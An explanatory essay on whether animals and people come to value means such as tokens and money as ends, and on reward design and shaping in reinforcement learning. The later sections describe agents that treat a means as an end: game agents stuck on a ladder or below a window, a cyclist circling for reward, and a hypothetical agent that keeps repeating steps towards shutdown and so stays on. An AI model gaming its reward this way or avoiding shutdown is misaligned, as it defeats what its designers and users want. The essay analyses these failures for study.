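A learned reward can be several steps from an innate one, as the successful experiment is from the meal in the scientist's chain. Robert Rescorla studied this with second-order conditioning, in which animals learn to respond to a tone that has only predicted a light paired with food. In one experiment that Rigoli describes, the experimenter then made the food less desirable by feeding the animals until they were full or by making them ill.

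The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. This is surprising because the tone predicted only the light. Rigoli argues that the animals valued the light partly as a means to food and partly for itself, but valued the tone only for itself.

A cached forecast explains the result too. The tone gained its value when the light was valuable, and food had never directly followed the tone. If the tone did not bring food to mind, the animals had nothing to re-evaluate and fell back on the cached value. The same explanation covers experiments with electric shocks. Rats learned that one cue came before a shock and that a second cue came before the first. The experimenter then presented the first cue without the shock until the rats stopped reacting to it. They still reacted to the second cue because its value had not yet been corrected.

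Rescorla measured how animals responded to a tone, not whether they would work to hear it. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether animals work for a second-order cue after the food is spoiled.

### A cue that rats follow but do not seek

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, found that an animal can connect a cue with food without wanting the cue. They played 22 rats two pairs of sounds, 12 times each. The sounds' roles varied from rat to rat, but in a typical case white noise came before a tone, and a clicking sound came before a siren. None of these sounds had ever come with food. Over the next four days, the tone came before two sucrose pellets 48 times, while no food followed the siren.

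The researchers then removed the food port and put in two levers. Pressing one played two seconds of white noise, and pressing the other played two seconds of clicking. Over half an hour, the rats pressed neither lever much and showed no preference. When the levers played the tone and the siren instead, the rats pressed more for the tone.

Although the rats would not work to hear the noise, they still remembered that it came before the tone. When the food port was back, they spent more time looking for food there during the noise than during the clicking.

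In a second experiment with 15 rats, Sharpe and colleagues reversed the order of training. The rats first heard the tone before getting food, and then heard the noise before the tone. These rats worked for the noise about as much as for the tone.

The usual learning rule explains the difference. In the first experiment, the tone had no value yet when it followed the noise, so the noise gained none. By the time the tone became valuable, the noise no longer came before it. In the second experiment, the tone was already valuable when it followed the noise, so the noise could gain some of that value.

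A cue seems to become attractive only when it comes before something that is already valuable. At the food port, the rats behaved as though they had planned ahead, reasoning from the noise to the tone and from the tone to the food, yet the noise did not become attractive to them. This result counts against the claim that anything an animal expects to lead to food becomes worth seeking.

This result calls for some caution because the rats always had the noise test before the tone test, and in the first experiment they had last heard the noise several days earlier. The comparison between the two orders of training also relies on separate groups of rats. Even if we accept the result, it concerns how a cue gains value. We can't tell from it whether that value is a forecast or a new reward, because the same pairing would produce either.

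### Chimpanzees with poker chips

Lights and tones are poor models of money because animals cannot save or spend them. In the 1930s, researchers gave chimpanzees tokens that they could save and spend. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, describe a 1936 experiment by Wolfe in which three chimpanzees chose between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. Wolfe deprived the animals of either food or water for 16 hours beforehand, alternating between food and water deprivation every two days.

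All three chimpanzees generally chose the chips that bought what they lacked. The preference was stronger in other chimpanzees that went 24 hours without either food or water but had plenty of the other beforehand. If the chips had become ends with a fixed reward, thirst should not have changed which colour the chimpanzees preferred. This suggests that the chips were largely means, but it does not show that the chimpanzees planned each trade. With repeated switches, they could have learned separately that yellow chips were good when they were thirsty and black ones when they were hungry. They could also have found all chips slightly rewarding in themselves, since a small extra reward for either colour would not have changed their choices.

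Wolfe and Cowles each compared tokens with food as rewards for chimpanzees. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both studies as evidence that chimpanzees can connect a token with the value of a food and respond similarly to the two. This shows that tokens are effective rewards in the everyday sense, but they could be effective only because they predict food.

Later work has found mixed results on how well animals understand tokens. According to *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward*, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could represent the total value of several different tokens. In other experiments, monkeys did not use their tokens to get a reward or failed to plan ahead to get more later. An animal that collects tokens without planning to spend them might want the tokens for their own sake, or it might just be bad at planning.

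DeFulio and colleagues trained six pigeons to peck a key to turn on token lights, then peck another for the chance to exchange them. Some tokens could be exchanged for food, some for water, and some for either. Thirsty pigeons earned more of the all-purpose tokens than of the others, which is better evidence than Rigoli had for Skinner's idea that a cue linked to several innate rewards is especially attractive. When the researchers required more pecks for one kind of token, the pigeons generally earned fewer of that kind. When the all-purpose tokens required more pecks, the pigeons earned more of the single-purpose ones. We would expect these results if the tokens were merely useful to the pigeons, so they don't require the pigeons to want tokens for themselves.

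A more direct test would be to let an animal keep earning tokens after it can no longer exchange them for anything. *Token Reinforcement*, published by the Association for Behavior Analysis International, describes the processes behind token rewards as largely unexplored, so the best guide is more general research on extinction, the fading of a learned response when the reward no longer follows. Because learned rewards usually fade in this way, chimpanzees should work less and less for chips they can't exchange.

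But fading does not always mean the value is gone. After an animal stops responding to a cue in one cage, the response can return in a different cage or after some time has passed. Rigoli suggests that learned rewards may behave similarly, although nobody has studied this systematically. If they do, a chimpanzee that has stopped collecting chips in the laboratory might start again somewhere else. An experimenter who watched it only in the laboratory would wrongly conclude that the chips had lost their value.

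### Money as a tool and money as a drug

In 2006, the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley set out two theories of why people want money. On the tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things they want, and only to the extent that they can. On the drug theory, money also appeals to motives that evolved for something else, much as nicotine acts on receptors that evolved to respond to one of the body's own chemicals. Lea and Webley thought the tool theory explained a great deal but not everything, and tentatively suggested that money also exploits human tendencies to trade favours and to play with objects.

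The tool theory fits what happens when a currency collapses. When prices rise every day, people hurry to exchange their banknotes for goods or a foreign currency. They do not seem to value the notes enough to keep them for their own sake.

Other behaviour fits less well with the idea that money is purely a tool, which implies that people should care only about what it buys. Suppose someone's monthly pay rises from $1,000 to $1,050 while prices rise by 10%. The new pay buys only as much as about $955 did before, but many people would still be pleased with the raise. Economists call this the money illusion. However, the pleasure could also come from a cached value of the dollar that people learned when prices were lower.

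A miser's savings can protect him from hunger and from dependence on his relatives even if he never spends them, so he may want money only as a tool. To show that he wants it for itself, we would have to find that he still wants it when it no longer makes him safer.

Even then, this would not show that learning had turned money into an end. On Rigoli's account, a coin becomes rewarding because it has led to food, warmth and approval, whereas on the drug theory it is rewarding because it appeals to motives people already have. A defender of the innate-only view could accept the drug theory by adding a pleasure in trading or collecting to the list of innate rewards.

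Money is harder to test than the light in a rat experiment because adults have used money for decades. Rigoli notes that actions tend to resist devaluation after long training but not after short training. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of learned rewards, but if it is, an outdated estimate of money's value could last a long time.

The delay between getting money and using it may matter too. *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (Eder, 2016) suggests that devaluing an outcome weakens a cue's power to prompt actions that lead to it only if the outcome becomes unpleasant and is consumed immediately. People do not consume money, and it usually becomes useless rather than unpleasant. A cue for money might therefore keep prompting people to act after the money has lost its worth, even if they never wanted it for its own sake.

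### What brain scans of money and food show

Brain imaging could help show whether money is a reward in the same sense as food, by testing whether both activate the same parts of the brain. Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues (2020), in *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards*, report that the areas involved in innate and learned rewards partly overlap. When people anticipate either kind of reward, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down at the front of the brain, reflects its value. Innate rewards also involve areas around the hypothalamus, and learned ones involve the posterior cingulate cortex, further back in the brain.

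Two rewards can activate the same brain area through different neurons, because each point in a scan averages over a huge number of them. Matyjek and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received either money or praise. Both rewards activated part of the striatum, and larger rewards produced more activity. A second team reanalysed the data with machine learning and found only a weak relationship between the patterns for money and for praise. This suggests that some neurons respond to both rewards, while others respond to only one.

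Even if the overlap were complete, it would not show that money is an end, because money also has a high value on the innate-only view. Its value comes from the food and comfort that people expect it to bring, so a brain area that tracks value should respond to money as well as to food. An unexpected payment also causes a prediction error, as a successful experiment does for the scientist, even though neither is in the reward function.

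Activity in dopamine neurons is also uncertain evidence that a cue has value. Sharpe and colleagues say that in their laboratory's earlier work, these neurons responded to preconditioned cues like the white noise. Yet the rats would not work for such a cue. If the cue had no value, the neurons must have been signalling something else, perhaps an error in predicting which sensation would come next.

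Differences in brain activity between money and food are just as hard to interpret. A person might taste juice immediately, but see a picture of a coin and receive the money after the experiment. Matyjek and colleagues point out that delay can affect brain activity by itself, and that rewards also differ in how long they last and whether people can touch them. Any of these differences could explain separate activity for money and food. Imaging would be more useful if researchers scanned people before and after the money became worthless.

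### Are such cues only signposts?

Another possibility is that cues guide behaviour only by providing information and are not rewards, even learned ones. A driver who follows a sign to a petrol station does not enjoy the sign or want to own it. Similarly, a rat might take a light as a sign that food is near, and a worker might take coins as a sign of which jobs lead to a comfortable life. On this view, the animal does more of whatever produces the cue because the cue indicates that it is getting closer to what it wants.

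The signpost reading fits Wolfe's chimpanzees, which preferred the chips that led to what they needed. It also fits the sound that signalled only which flavour to expect, since rats stopped working for it once they disliked the food. It fits the ordinary food cues in the devaluation tests less well. A sign to something unwanted is no use, but the rats kept working for cues to food they would not eat. To defend the signpost reading, one would have to say that the rats were acting on outdated information.

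In both experiments by Sharpe and colleagues, the white noise guided rats to the food port, but rats worked to hear it in only one of them. Guidance alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a cue worth working for.

In *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016), ten pigeons chose between two symbols. One symbol sometimes led to a coloured light that was always followed by food ten seconds later, and otherwise led to ten seconds of darkness and no food. The other symbol always led to a different light, and food followed it half the time.

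At first, each option brought food half the time, and the pigeons chose the one with the reliable light 89% of the time. The researchers then made the reliable light rarer, so that this option brought food only 25% of the time, and later 12.5%. The pigeons still chose it 87% and 80% of the time, respectively, even though the other option still brought food half the time.

A pigeon that used the lights only as signals of food should have chosen the option with more food. The reliable light was more informative, but the pigeon had already made its choice and could not use the information to get anything extra. This suggests that the light was attractive in its own right.

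The pigeons were clearly not just following signs to the most food, but adding a learned reward to the food does not explain their choice either. Suppose food is worth 1 and each light has an extra reward equal to the chance of food after it. The option with the reliable light is then worth 0.125 × (1 + 1) = 0.25, and the other is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the pigeons should still choose the second. Smith and colleagues propose that pigeons judge an option by how good its light is when it appears, and take little account of how often that happens. In line with this, when the researchers made the second option's light more reliable, the pigeons' preference weakened only once that light was also always followed by food.

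### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Devaluation tests so far have usually ended too soon. In a better experiment, researchers would make sure the subjects knew the token was now worthless, then observe them long enough for any outdated estimate of its value to fade. This would be easier with people than with rats, because an experimenter can tell people that the exchange has ended.

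Suppose volunteers spend several weeks earning tokens. Blue tokens buy snacks and drinks, while grey ones, which they earn equally often, buy nothing. Red tokens also buy snacks, but at prices that change from time to time. Researchers could estimate each volunteer's learning rate from how quickly they adjust to a new price.

The experimenter then announces that blue tokens no longer buy anything, and collects all tokens after each session so that nobody can save them in case the exchange reopens. The volunteers make 200 choices between a key that gives a blue token and one that gives a grey token. In a separate group, each person also has the goal of collecting one colour, and the goal switches to the other colour halfway through. Everyone chooses in private, so they have less reason to please the experimenter.

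| Account | Expected choices after the exchange ends |
|---|---|
| All reward is innate, and people plan | No preference as soon as they hear the news |
| All reward is innate, and people use cached values | A preference for blue that fades at each person's measured learning rate |
| Learned rewards become ends | A preference for blue that lasts longer than the measured rate predicts |
| Current goals decide | A preference for the colour each person is trying to collect, which switches with the goal |
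| Tokens are signposts | No preference once people know that neither colour leads to anything |

With a learning rate of 0.1, a cached value falls below 5% of its original level after 29 tokens that buy nothing. If a volunteer still preferred blue after 200 choices, an outdated estimate would therefore be an unlikely explanation. The researchers should repeat the test on another day in a different room, because a preference that has faded in one place may return in another.

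A preference that faded at exactly the expected rate would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both a cached forecast and a learned reward that loses its value at that same rate when nothing follows it. The volunteers' choices could not distinguish the two, since both would produce the same number of presses on the same keys.

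## Does an agent gain or lose by treating a means as an end?

A miser who wants coins for their own sake may do very well by his own standards while he goes hungry. To judge whether wanting the coins helps or harms him, we need a measure of success that is separate from his rewards. This could be the number of offspring an animal raises, or a score that a machine's designer cares about.

### Choosing a reward function by its results

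Singh and colleagues make this separation precise in their optimal reward framework. They start with an agent that learns in a fixed way, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments. A fitness function, F, then scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is

r* = the candidate r with the highest expected F(h)

where h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from r in an environment picked at random.

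One of the candidate reward functions rewards fitness directly. If fitness is the number of meals, for example, it rewards only eating. The optimal reward function can never do worse than this one, because the search includes it. This is true by definition, so the simulations are useful mainly for showing how large the gain can be and where it comes from.

In the boxes simulation described earlier, the best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes. When food was available throughout the agent's life, a hungry agent received 0.1 for having just opened a box and 0.2 if the other box was open too, compared with −0.02 when both were closed. The reward function could not specify where to go, because the boxes were in different corners in different lives. It encoded the fact that boxes must be opened before eating, which was true in every life, and the agent's learned values covered what varied,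 such as the boxes' locations.

The gain was much larger in a second simulation. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, divided into three corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, but the bird can't see it until they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

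The bird plans using a record of what has followed each action in each place. But it does not account for where it last ate, so it expects more food where it has already found some. No worm will appear there until it has eaten somewhere else, so a bird that cares only about eating gets stuck.

Singh and colleagues therefore added a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

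Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bracket in the second term is 1 − 1/1 = 0 if the bird repeats an action immediately and 0.9 if it does so after ten steps. The table gives averages over 200 lives.

| Reward function | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No rewards, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
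| Best combination | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Exploring is only a means of finding worms, but the best reward function gave it nearly seven times as much weight as eating. The bird gained as much as it did from this because its planning was poorly suited to its world. A bird that remembered where it last ate could have searched the other two corridors without any extra reward.

### Why a limited learner can gain

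Singh and colleagues cite an analysis by Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with unlimited time and a full understanding of the world would do best by simply maximising its expected number of descendants. Such an agent would not need rewards for means such as eating and sex, but these rewards are useful to agents that lack that understanding.

One limit of learned value is that it can take many episodes to reach early steps. In the scientist's chain from experiment to meal, value passed back one step per episode, so the value of a situation ten steps before the only reward would stay at 0 until the tenth episode. If an early step has its own reward, the agent learns something the first time it gets there.

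Agents are also limited in how far ahead they can plan. An agent that plans three steps ahead can't see which path leads to food six steps away, but it can follow a path with something rewarding on it. In animals, a learned reward can serve as this kind of planning shortcut. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) argues more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents.

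These gains depend on choosing the means well. In the boxes simulation, for example, some reward functions led agents to neglect eating. Singh and colleagues still endorse the standard advice to designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should do so. Their own reward functions did better because they had tested so many candidates against fitness.

### Rewards that change with experience

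Testing every candidate is practical only in very small worlds. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that improves the reward function during the agent's life. Gradient ascent means changing each adjustable number slightly in whichever direction raises a score. If a slightly larger b would help the bird find more worms, the method increases b a little and repeats the calculation.

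*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* extends this approach to agents that also improve their behaviour by gradient ascent. The agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, including the internal reward, while a second process adjusts the internal reward so that the agent does better at the original task.

Both methods need a score to optimize. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to do without one. He simulated a population of creatures called Ents, which eat, reproduce and die. Their reward function has separate weights for food, offspring, pain and several kinds of exchangeable goods, including coins. The weight for pain is fixed, but the others can change each time an Ent gives birth. The parent compares the reward it has accumulated from each source with what it expected by that age, then passes on slightly larger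 weights for sources that gave more than expected and slightly smaller weights for those that gave less.

Coins are useless to Ents, but Bailey initially gave them a weight of 0.3, the same as food. He then dropped more and more coins into the world. With fixed rewards and no further learning, a steady supply of 50 or more coins every ten seconds always wiped out the population, because the Ents spent too much time collecting them. He tested whether populations could survive an increase from 10 coins to well beyond this level:

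| Conditions | Populations surviving a slower increase | Populations surviving a faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| No further learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, changing rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, changing rewards and evolving bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone only delayed the collapse, because the Ents were still learning to earn the same rewards. When the rewards could change, the weight for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, and the Ents left many coins on the ground.

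In another test, coins gave the Ents energy and made them more likely to reproduce. The weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1, while the weight for food fell to 0.13 or less. The populations came to treat collecting coins, a useful means, as an end. All 12 populations survived, but they might also have survived with their original rewards, since the coins were good for them.

Under Bailey's rule, an Ent that collects more coins than expected passes on a larger weight for coins, even if coins harm it. The weight still falls across the population, because Ents that waste time on coins have fewer young, but this correction can come too late. When coins were strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died out.

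### Stuck one step before the goal

In these simulations, bad rewards showed up as lower fitness or survival. A machine that serves people often has no such check, because nobody can write down exactly what those people want. It has to infer their rewards, and may mistake a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, it should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

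Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much reward an agent can lose by treating a means as an end. We can picture it as the life of a scientist who waits for an idea, sets up an experiment and makes a discovery. A day of waiting gives a reward of 0, a day of setting up gives −1, and a discovery gives M, here 20. Each day she waits, she has a 1/100 chance of getting an idea and moving on to setting up. She can then make the discovery the next day or keep setting up. After a discovery, she returns to waiting.

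The intended cycle takes 102 days on average, with 100 days of waiting, one of setting up and one of discovery. Its total reward is −1 + 20 = 19, or 19/102 ≈ 0.19 per day. Her worst option is to keep setting up forever, which averages −1 per day.

Now suppose an agent in her position learns from a reward function that wrongly gives setting up a reward of 1. Setting up forever then appears to earn 1 per day, while the cycle appears to earn only 21/102 ≈ 0.21. The agent keeps setting up, and its true average is −1. The table shows how large the error has to be:

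| Reward given to setting up | Apparent average for setting up forever | Apparent average for the cycle | True average of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | −1 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.198 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.206 | −1 |

If setting up has a reward of x, staying there looks better than the cycle when x > (x + 20)/102, so x must exceed 20/101, or about 0.198. This is less than 1% of the reward for a discovery. It is enough because the agent can collect it every day but can make a discovery only about once every 102 days.

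Marklund and colleagues describe this error as a mixture of reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the reward the agent learns from, and β (beta) is the degree to which r̂ treats a means as an end. Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference. V measures how much more reward a state leads to than the long-run average. Starting from setting up, the scientist collects a reward of 19 over two days before she is waiting again, while two average days would bring 0.37. Setting up is therefore worth about 18.6 more than waiting, and by the same calculation a discovery is worth about 19.8 more.

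With β at 0.05, setting up has a reward of −0.02 in this mixture, and the agent still follows the cycle. With β at 0.07, the reward is 0.37 and the agent gets stuck. The threshold is about 0.061, but it drops to about 0.006 if a discovery is worth 200 and ideas come once every 1,000 days. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this result. However small the minimum degree of confusion, the agent ends up with an average reward of −1 if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the first state is small enough.

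### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

The second theorem shows how an agent could come to treat a means as an end. In a common method, which developers also use for language models, people compare two short pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer. A program then finds the reward function that best explains their choices, on the assumption that people prefer the piece that contains more reward.

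But people also consider what will happen next. Suppose someone compares two single steps that start in the same state and end in states A and B. On Marklund and colleagues' model, the person's preference depends on V(A) − V(B), since everything before that is the same. The program models the preference as depending on r̂(A) − r̂(B), so it fits the choices best when the two differences are equal. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states together, r̂ will equal V plus a constant, so the program will be using value as if it were reward.

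In the scientist's case, the learned rewards for waiting, setting up and discovery would be 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Setting up forever would appear to earn 18.6 per day, compared with (18.6 + 19.8)/102 ≈ 0.38 per day for the cycle. The third theorem gives the exact condition for this failure. With a 1/100 chance of leaving the first state, M only needs to exceed about 1.01.

These results are for a model of human choice in which people know the true value of every state. If people compared longer pieces of behaviour, the program would learn some mixture of reward and value instead. Marklund and colleagues also have no general theorem for realistic environments, but they expect trouble when the agent cannot often visit a highly rewarding state but can often visit a state with high value and low reward.

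Some video games meet both conditions. In one experiment, agents learned rewards from people and then played *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Finishing the level ended the game, but an agent could stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely, and it stayed there. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

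They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and then for longer. If the therapist gets a reward for each short success, and none after the patient is cured, it may never move on to longer periods. Similarly, an agent that gets a reward for each step towards shutting down might stay on to repeat those steps.

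### Rewarding progress instead of position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward means without this danger. A designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). The potential can be any estimate of how promising the situation is, including a learned value. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

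F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It therefore gains something on entering a promising situation and pays it back on leaving. To see the effect over a lifetime, we can discount the extra rewards from the first three steps and line them up:

F₀ = γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γF₁ = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ²F₂ = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms cancel in pairs, as in Gershman's derivation. After T steps, only two remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

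If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This changes the total for every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The same holds from any later situation s, which *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) expresses in symbols as the same drop of Φ(s) in the value of every action available in s.

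If the agent instead receives the potential Φ(s) itself at every step, the rewards don't cancel, and it can increase its total reward by staying in states where Φ is high. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes this as the difference between rewarding the level of Φ and rewarding an improvement in it.

We can compare the two in the scientist's example by using the learned values 0, 18.6 and 19.8 as potentials. The example uses long-run averages, so γ is 1. The extra rewards over T steps then add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and their average per step approaches zero as T grows.

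| Rewards | Average for the cycle | Average for setting up forever |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.19 | −1 |
| True rewards plus the level of Φ | 0.56 | 17.6 |
| True rewards plus the difference in Φ | 0.19 | −1 |

Rewarding differences gives the agent 18.6 when it starts setting up and another 1.2 when it makes a discovery, then takes away 19.8 when it goes back to waiting. If the agent keeps setting up, it gets nothing extra. Rewarding a level doesn't always do harm. In the earlier table, adding 1 to the reward for setting up still left the cycle as the better choice.

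The same reasoning explains a well-known failure in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. If each lap takes the cyclist 5 metres closer and then 5 metres further away, a reward for approaching gives it 5 on every lap, indefinitely. If the reward were instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting, the cyclist would gain 5 and lose 5 on each lap. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the general rule that the total rises and falls in potential around any loop are equal, so an agent rewarded only for the rises can keep earning reward by repeating a loop in which the potential changes.

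This bears on the dispute about learned rewards in people and animals. If Φ is the learned value V, adding the difference to the true reward gives r + γV(s′) − V(s), the prediction error. On the innate-only view, the scientist's pleasure at a successful morning was an error of +0.54, and a failed morning brought an error of −0.27. With one success for every two failures, these errors cancel out, so her pleasure gives her no reason to pursue success that leads nowhere. Rigoli's account adds the cached value itself, not a difference in value, to the reward function, which is why the person in the kitchen might open a fridge they knew was empty.

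### When the guarantee holds

If an episode can end, the potential must be 0 in every final state. Otherwise, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, no later step subtracts the last potential the agent received. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can leave by one of two exits. The first has a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and the second has a reward of 0.5 and a potential of 2. The second exit appears to be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, so the agent picks it even though its actual reward is lower.

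Time limits cause a similar problem. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, adding 1 to the potential of every non-final state lowers the total reward by 1 in an episode that reaches a final state. If a time limit of T steps cuts the episode off, the total falls by only 1 − γᵀ, which is 0.63 when γ is 0.99 and T is 100. This gives the agent slightly more reason to let time run out.

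Learned values also change as the agent learns. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the guarantee to potentials that change over time. For the guarantee to hold, the agent must subtract the same potential on leaving a situation that it added on arriving. If the potential was 5 on arrival, the agent subtracts 5 on leaving, even if it has since raised its estimate to 6.

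Potentials for actions can differ between the actions available in one situation, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses among them. Researchers once thought a method could turn any extra reward into a harmless potential of this kind, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the best policy.

Another possible safeguard is to reward each milestone only once, which prevents the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, a large bonus for setting up an experiment could lead the agent to start a bad one.

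Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a difference in potential is the only change of this type that is safe in every environment. Any other change makes a worse policy look best in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this work by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

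The guarantee also holds only if the differences are exact. Marklund and colleagues describe work by Knox and colleagues on feedback that measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. This is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s) when V is the true value under the best policy, so it is safe to use as the reward. But agents that learned from approximations of it did poorly in several simulated tasks. The errors in an approximation don't necessarily cancel when an agent follows a loop back to the state where it started.

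### What a harmless reward cannot do

Rewarding differences can speed up learning, but its effect is temporary. Suppose one agent receives only the true rewards and starts with value estimates equal to Φ. A second agent starts with estimates of 0 and also receives F. At first, the second agent's estimates are lower than the first's by Φ. If they have the same experiences, the second agent's prediction error is

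r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the first agent's estimate. The right-hand side is the first agent's error, so both make the same corrections and the gap between them never changes. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes, a fixed potential amounts to a set of starting values. A good potential gives the agent a head start and a bad one holds it back, but experience eventually overrides both.

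For Singh and colleagues, a reward that encourages a behavior only temporarily is seriously limited. In the version of the boxes simulation where food appeared late, a temporary incentive to open boxes might have worn off before there was anything to eat. Short-lived agents also may not find the best policy at all, so a guarantee that the added reward leaves that policy unchanged does little for them.

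The bird is the clearest example of this limit. When it was rewarded only for eating, the best plan according to its faulty model of the world got it stuck. Adding a difference in potential to the reward would not have changed that plan. To get unstuck, the bird needed a lasting reward for exploring, which changed its goal.

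## Adding rewards into one number or keeping them apart

The simulated bird had one reward for eating and another for exploring, and it learned only from their weighted sum. An agent can instead learn a separate value estimate for each reward and combine the estimates when it chooses an action. For example, a scientist who wants both pay and discoveries could keep one estimate of how good each project is overall, or separate estimates of its pay and how much it would teach her.

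### One sum and one weight

The simplest way to combine two rewards is

r = r₁ + βr₂

where β is now the weight on the second reward. Nothing else has to change after the addition. The agent needs one set of value estimates and one prediction error per step, and any of the learning rules described so far will work.

Choosing β is the hard part. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a small map. An agent earned 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top, and it also received a reward for novelty. A corridor along the bottom contained dots that moved at the start of each episode, so the corridor always looked new. Suppose novelty there is worth 0.5 per step before it is multiplied by β. The spot at the top is better when β is 1, because the corridor is then worth only 0.5 per step, but the corridor is better when β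 is 3, because it is then worth 1.5. The corridor is also easier to find, so an agent can get stuck there even when β is low enough to make the top better. In the experiment, agents with both rewards earned less at the top than agents with no novelty reward.

The novelty reward came from random network distillation, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of a second network whose random connections never change. The first network predicts poorly for unfamiliar sights and improves as they repeat, so the size of its error measures novelty.

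Chen and colleagues also compared agents on 61 Atari games. With the same β for every game, an agent that received novelty rewards as well as the game score had a 49% chance overall of outscoring one that received only the score. Novelty rewards helped a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge* but hurt performance in *James Bond*.

Tuning β for each game is slow, and the right value is hard to guess. A weight that made the two rewards about equal in size improved results in *James Bond* but worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*. Researchers consider *James Bond* easy to explore, yet a large weight on novelty worked better there than a very small one. The right β also depends on the scale of the game scores, so if a designer multiplies them all by ten, β has to be ten times larger to keep the same balance.

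### Weights that adapt during learning

An agent may need to explore in one place and not in another, which a fixed β cannot allow for. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight depend on the situation s:

r = task reward + 0.001 × β(s) × curiosity reward

The curiosity reward is the agent's error in predicting the results of its actions, and only errors above the recent average count. A small neural network sets the weight on this reward in each state, β(s), between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to make the weighted curiosity reward correlate with the task reward the agent later collects, and a penalty discourages weights far from 1. For example, if high curiosity rewards near a locked door tend to come before success, the weight there rises.

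Nguyen and Nguyen tested this on five tasks in simple grid worlds, such as finding a key to open a door. They compared it with five fixed weights and with no curiosity reward. In four of the tasks, the adaptive agent learned faster early on and its results varied less between runs. In two tasks where they examined the weights closely, most weights had dropped close to the minimum by the end of training, so the agent explored less once it had learned the task.

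In the fifth task, reaching a goal in a large empty room, the adaptive weights had no clear advantage. Until the agent reached the goal, the later task reward was nearly always zero. It varied too little to correlate with anything, so the weights stayed near 1. The method therefore helps least before the agent has found any reward, when it most needs to explore.

These results come from only five runs per method. The correlation can also mislead, because situations near a goal come before success whether or not the agent is curious there. The designer still has to choose the 0.001 and the limits on β(s), so the method reduces tuning without removing it.

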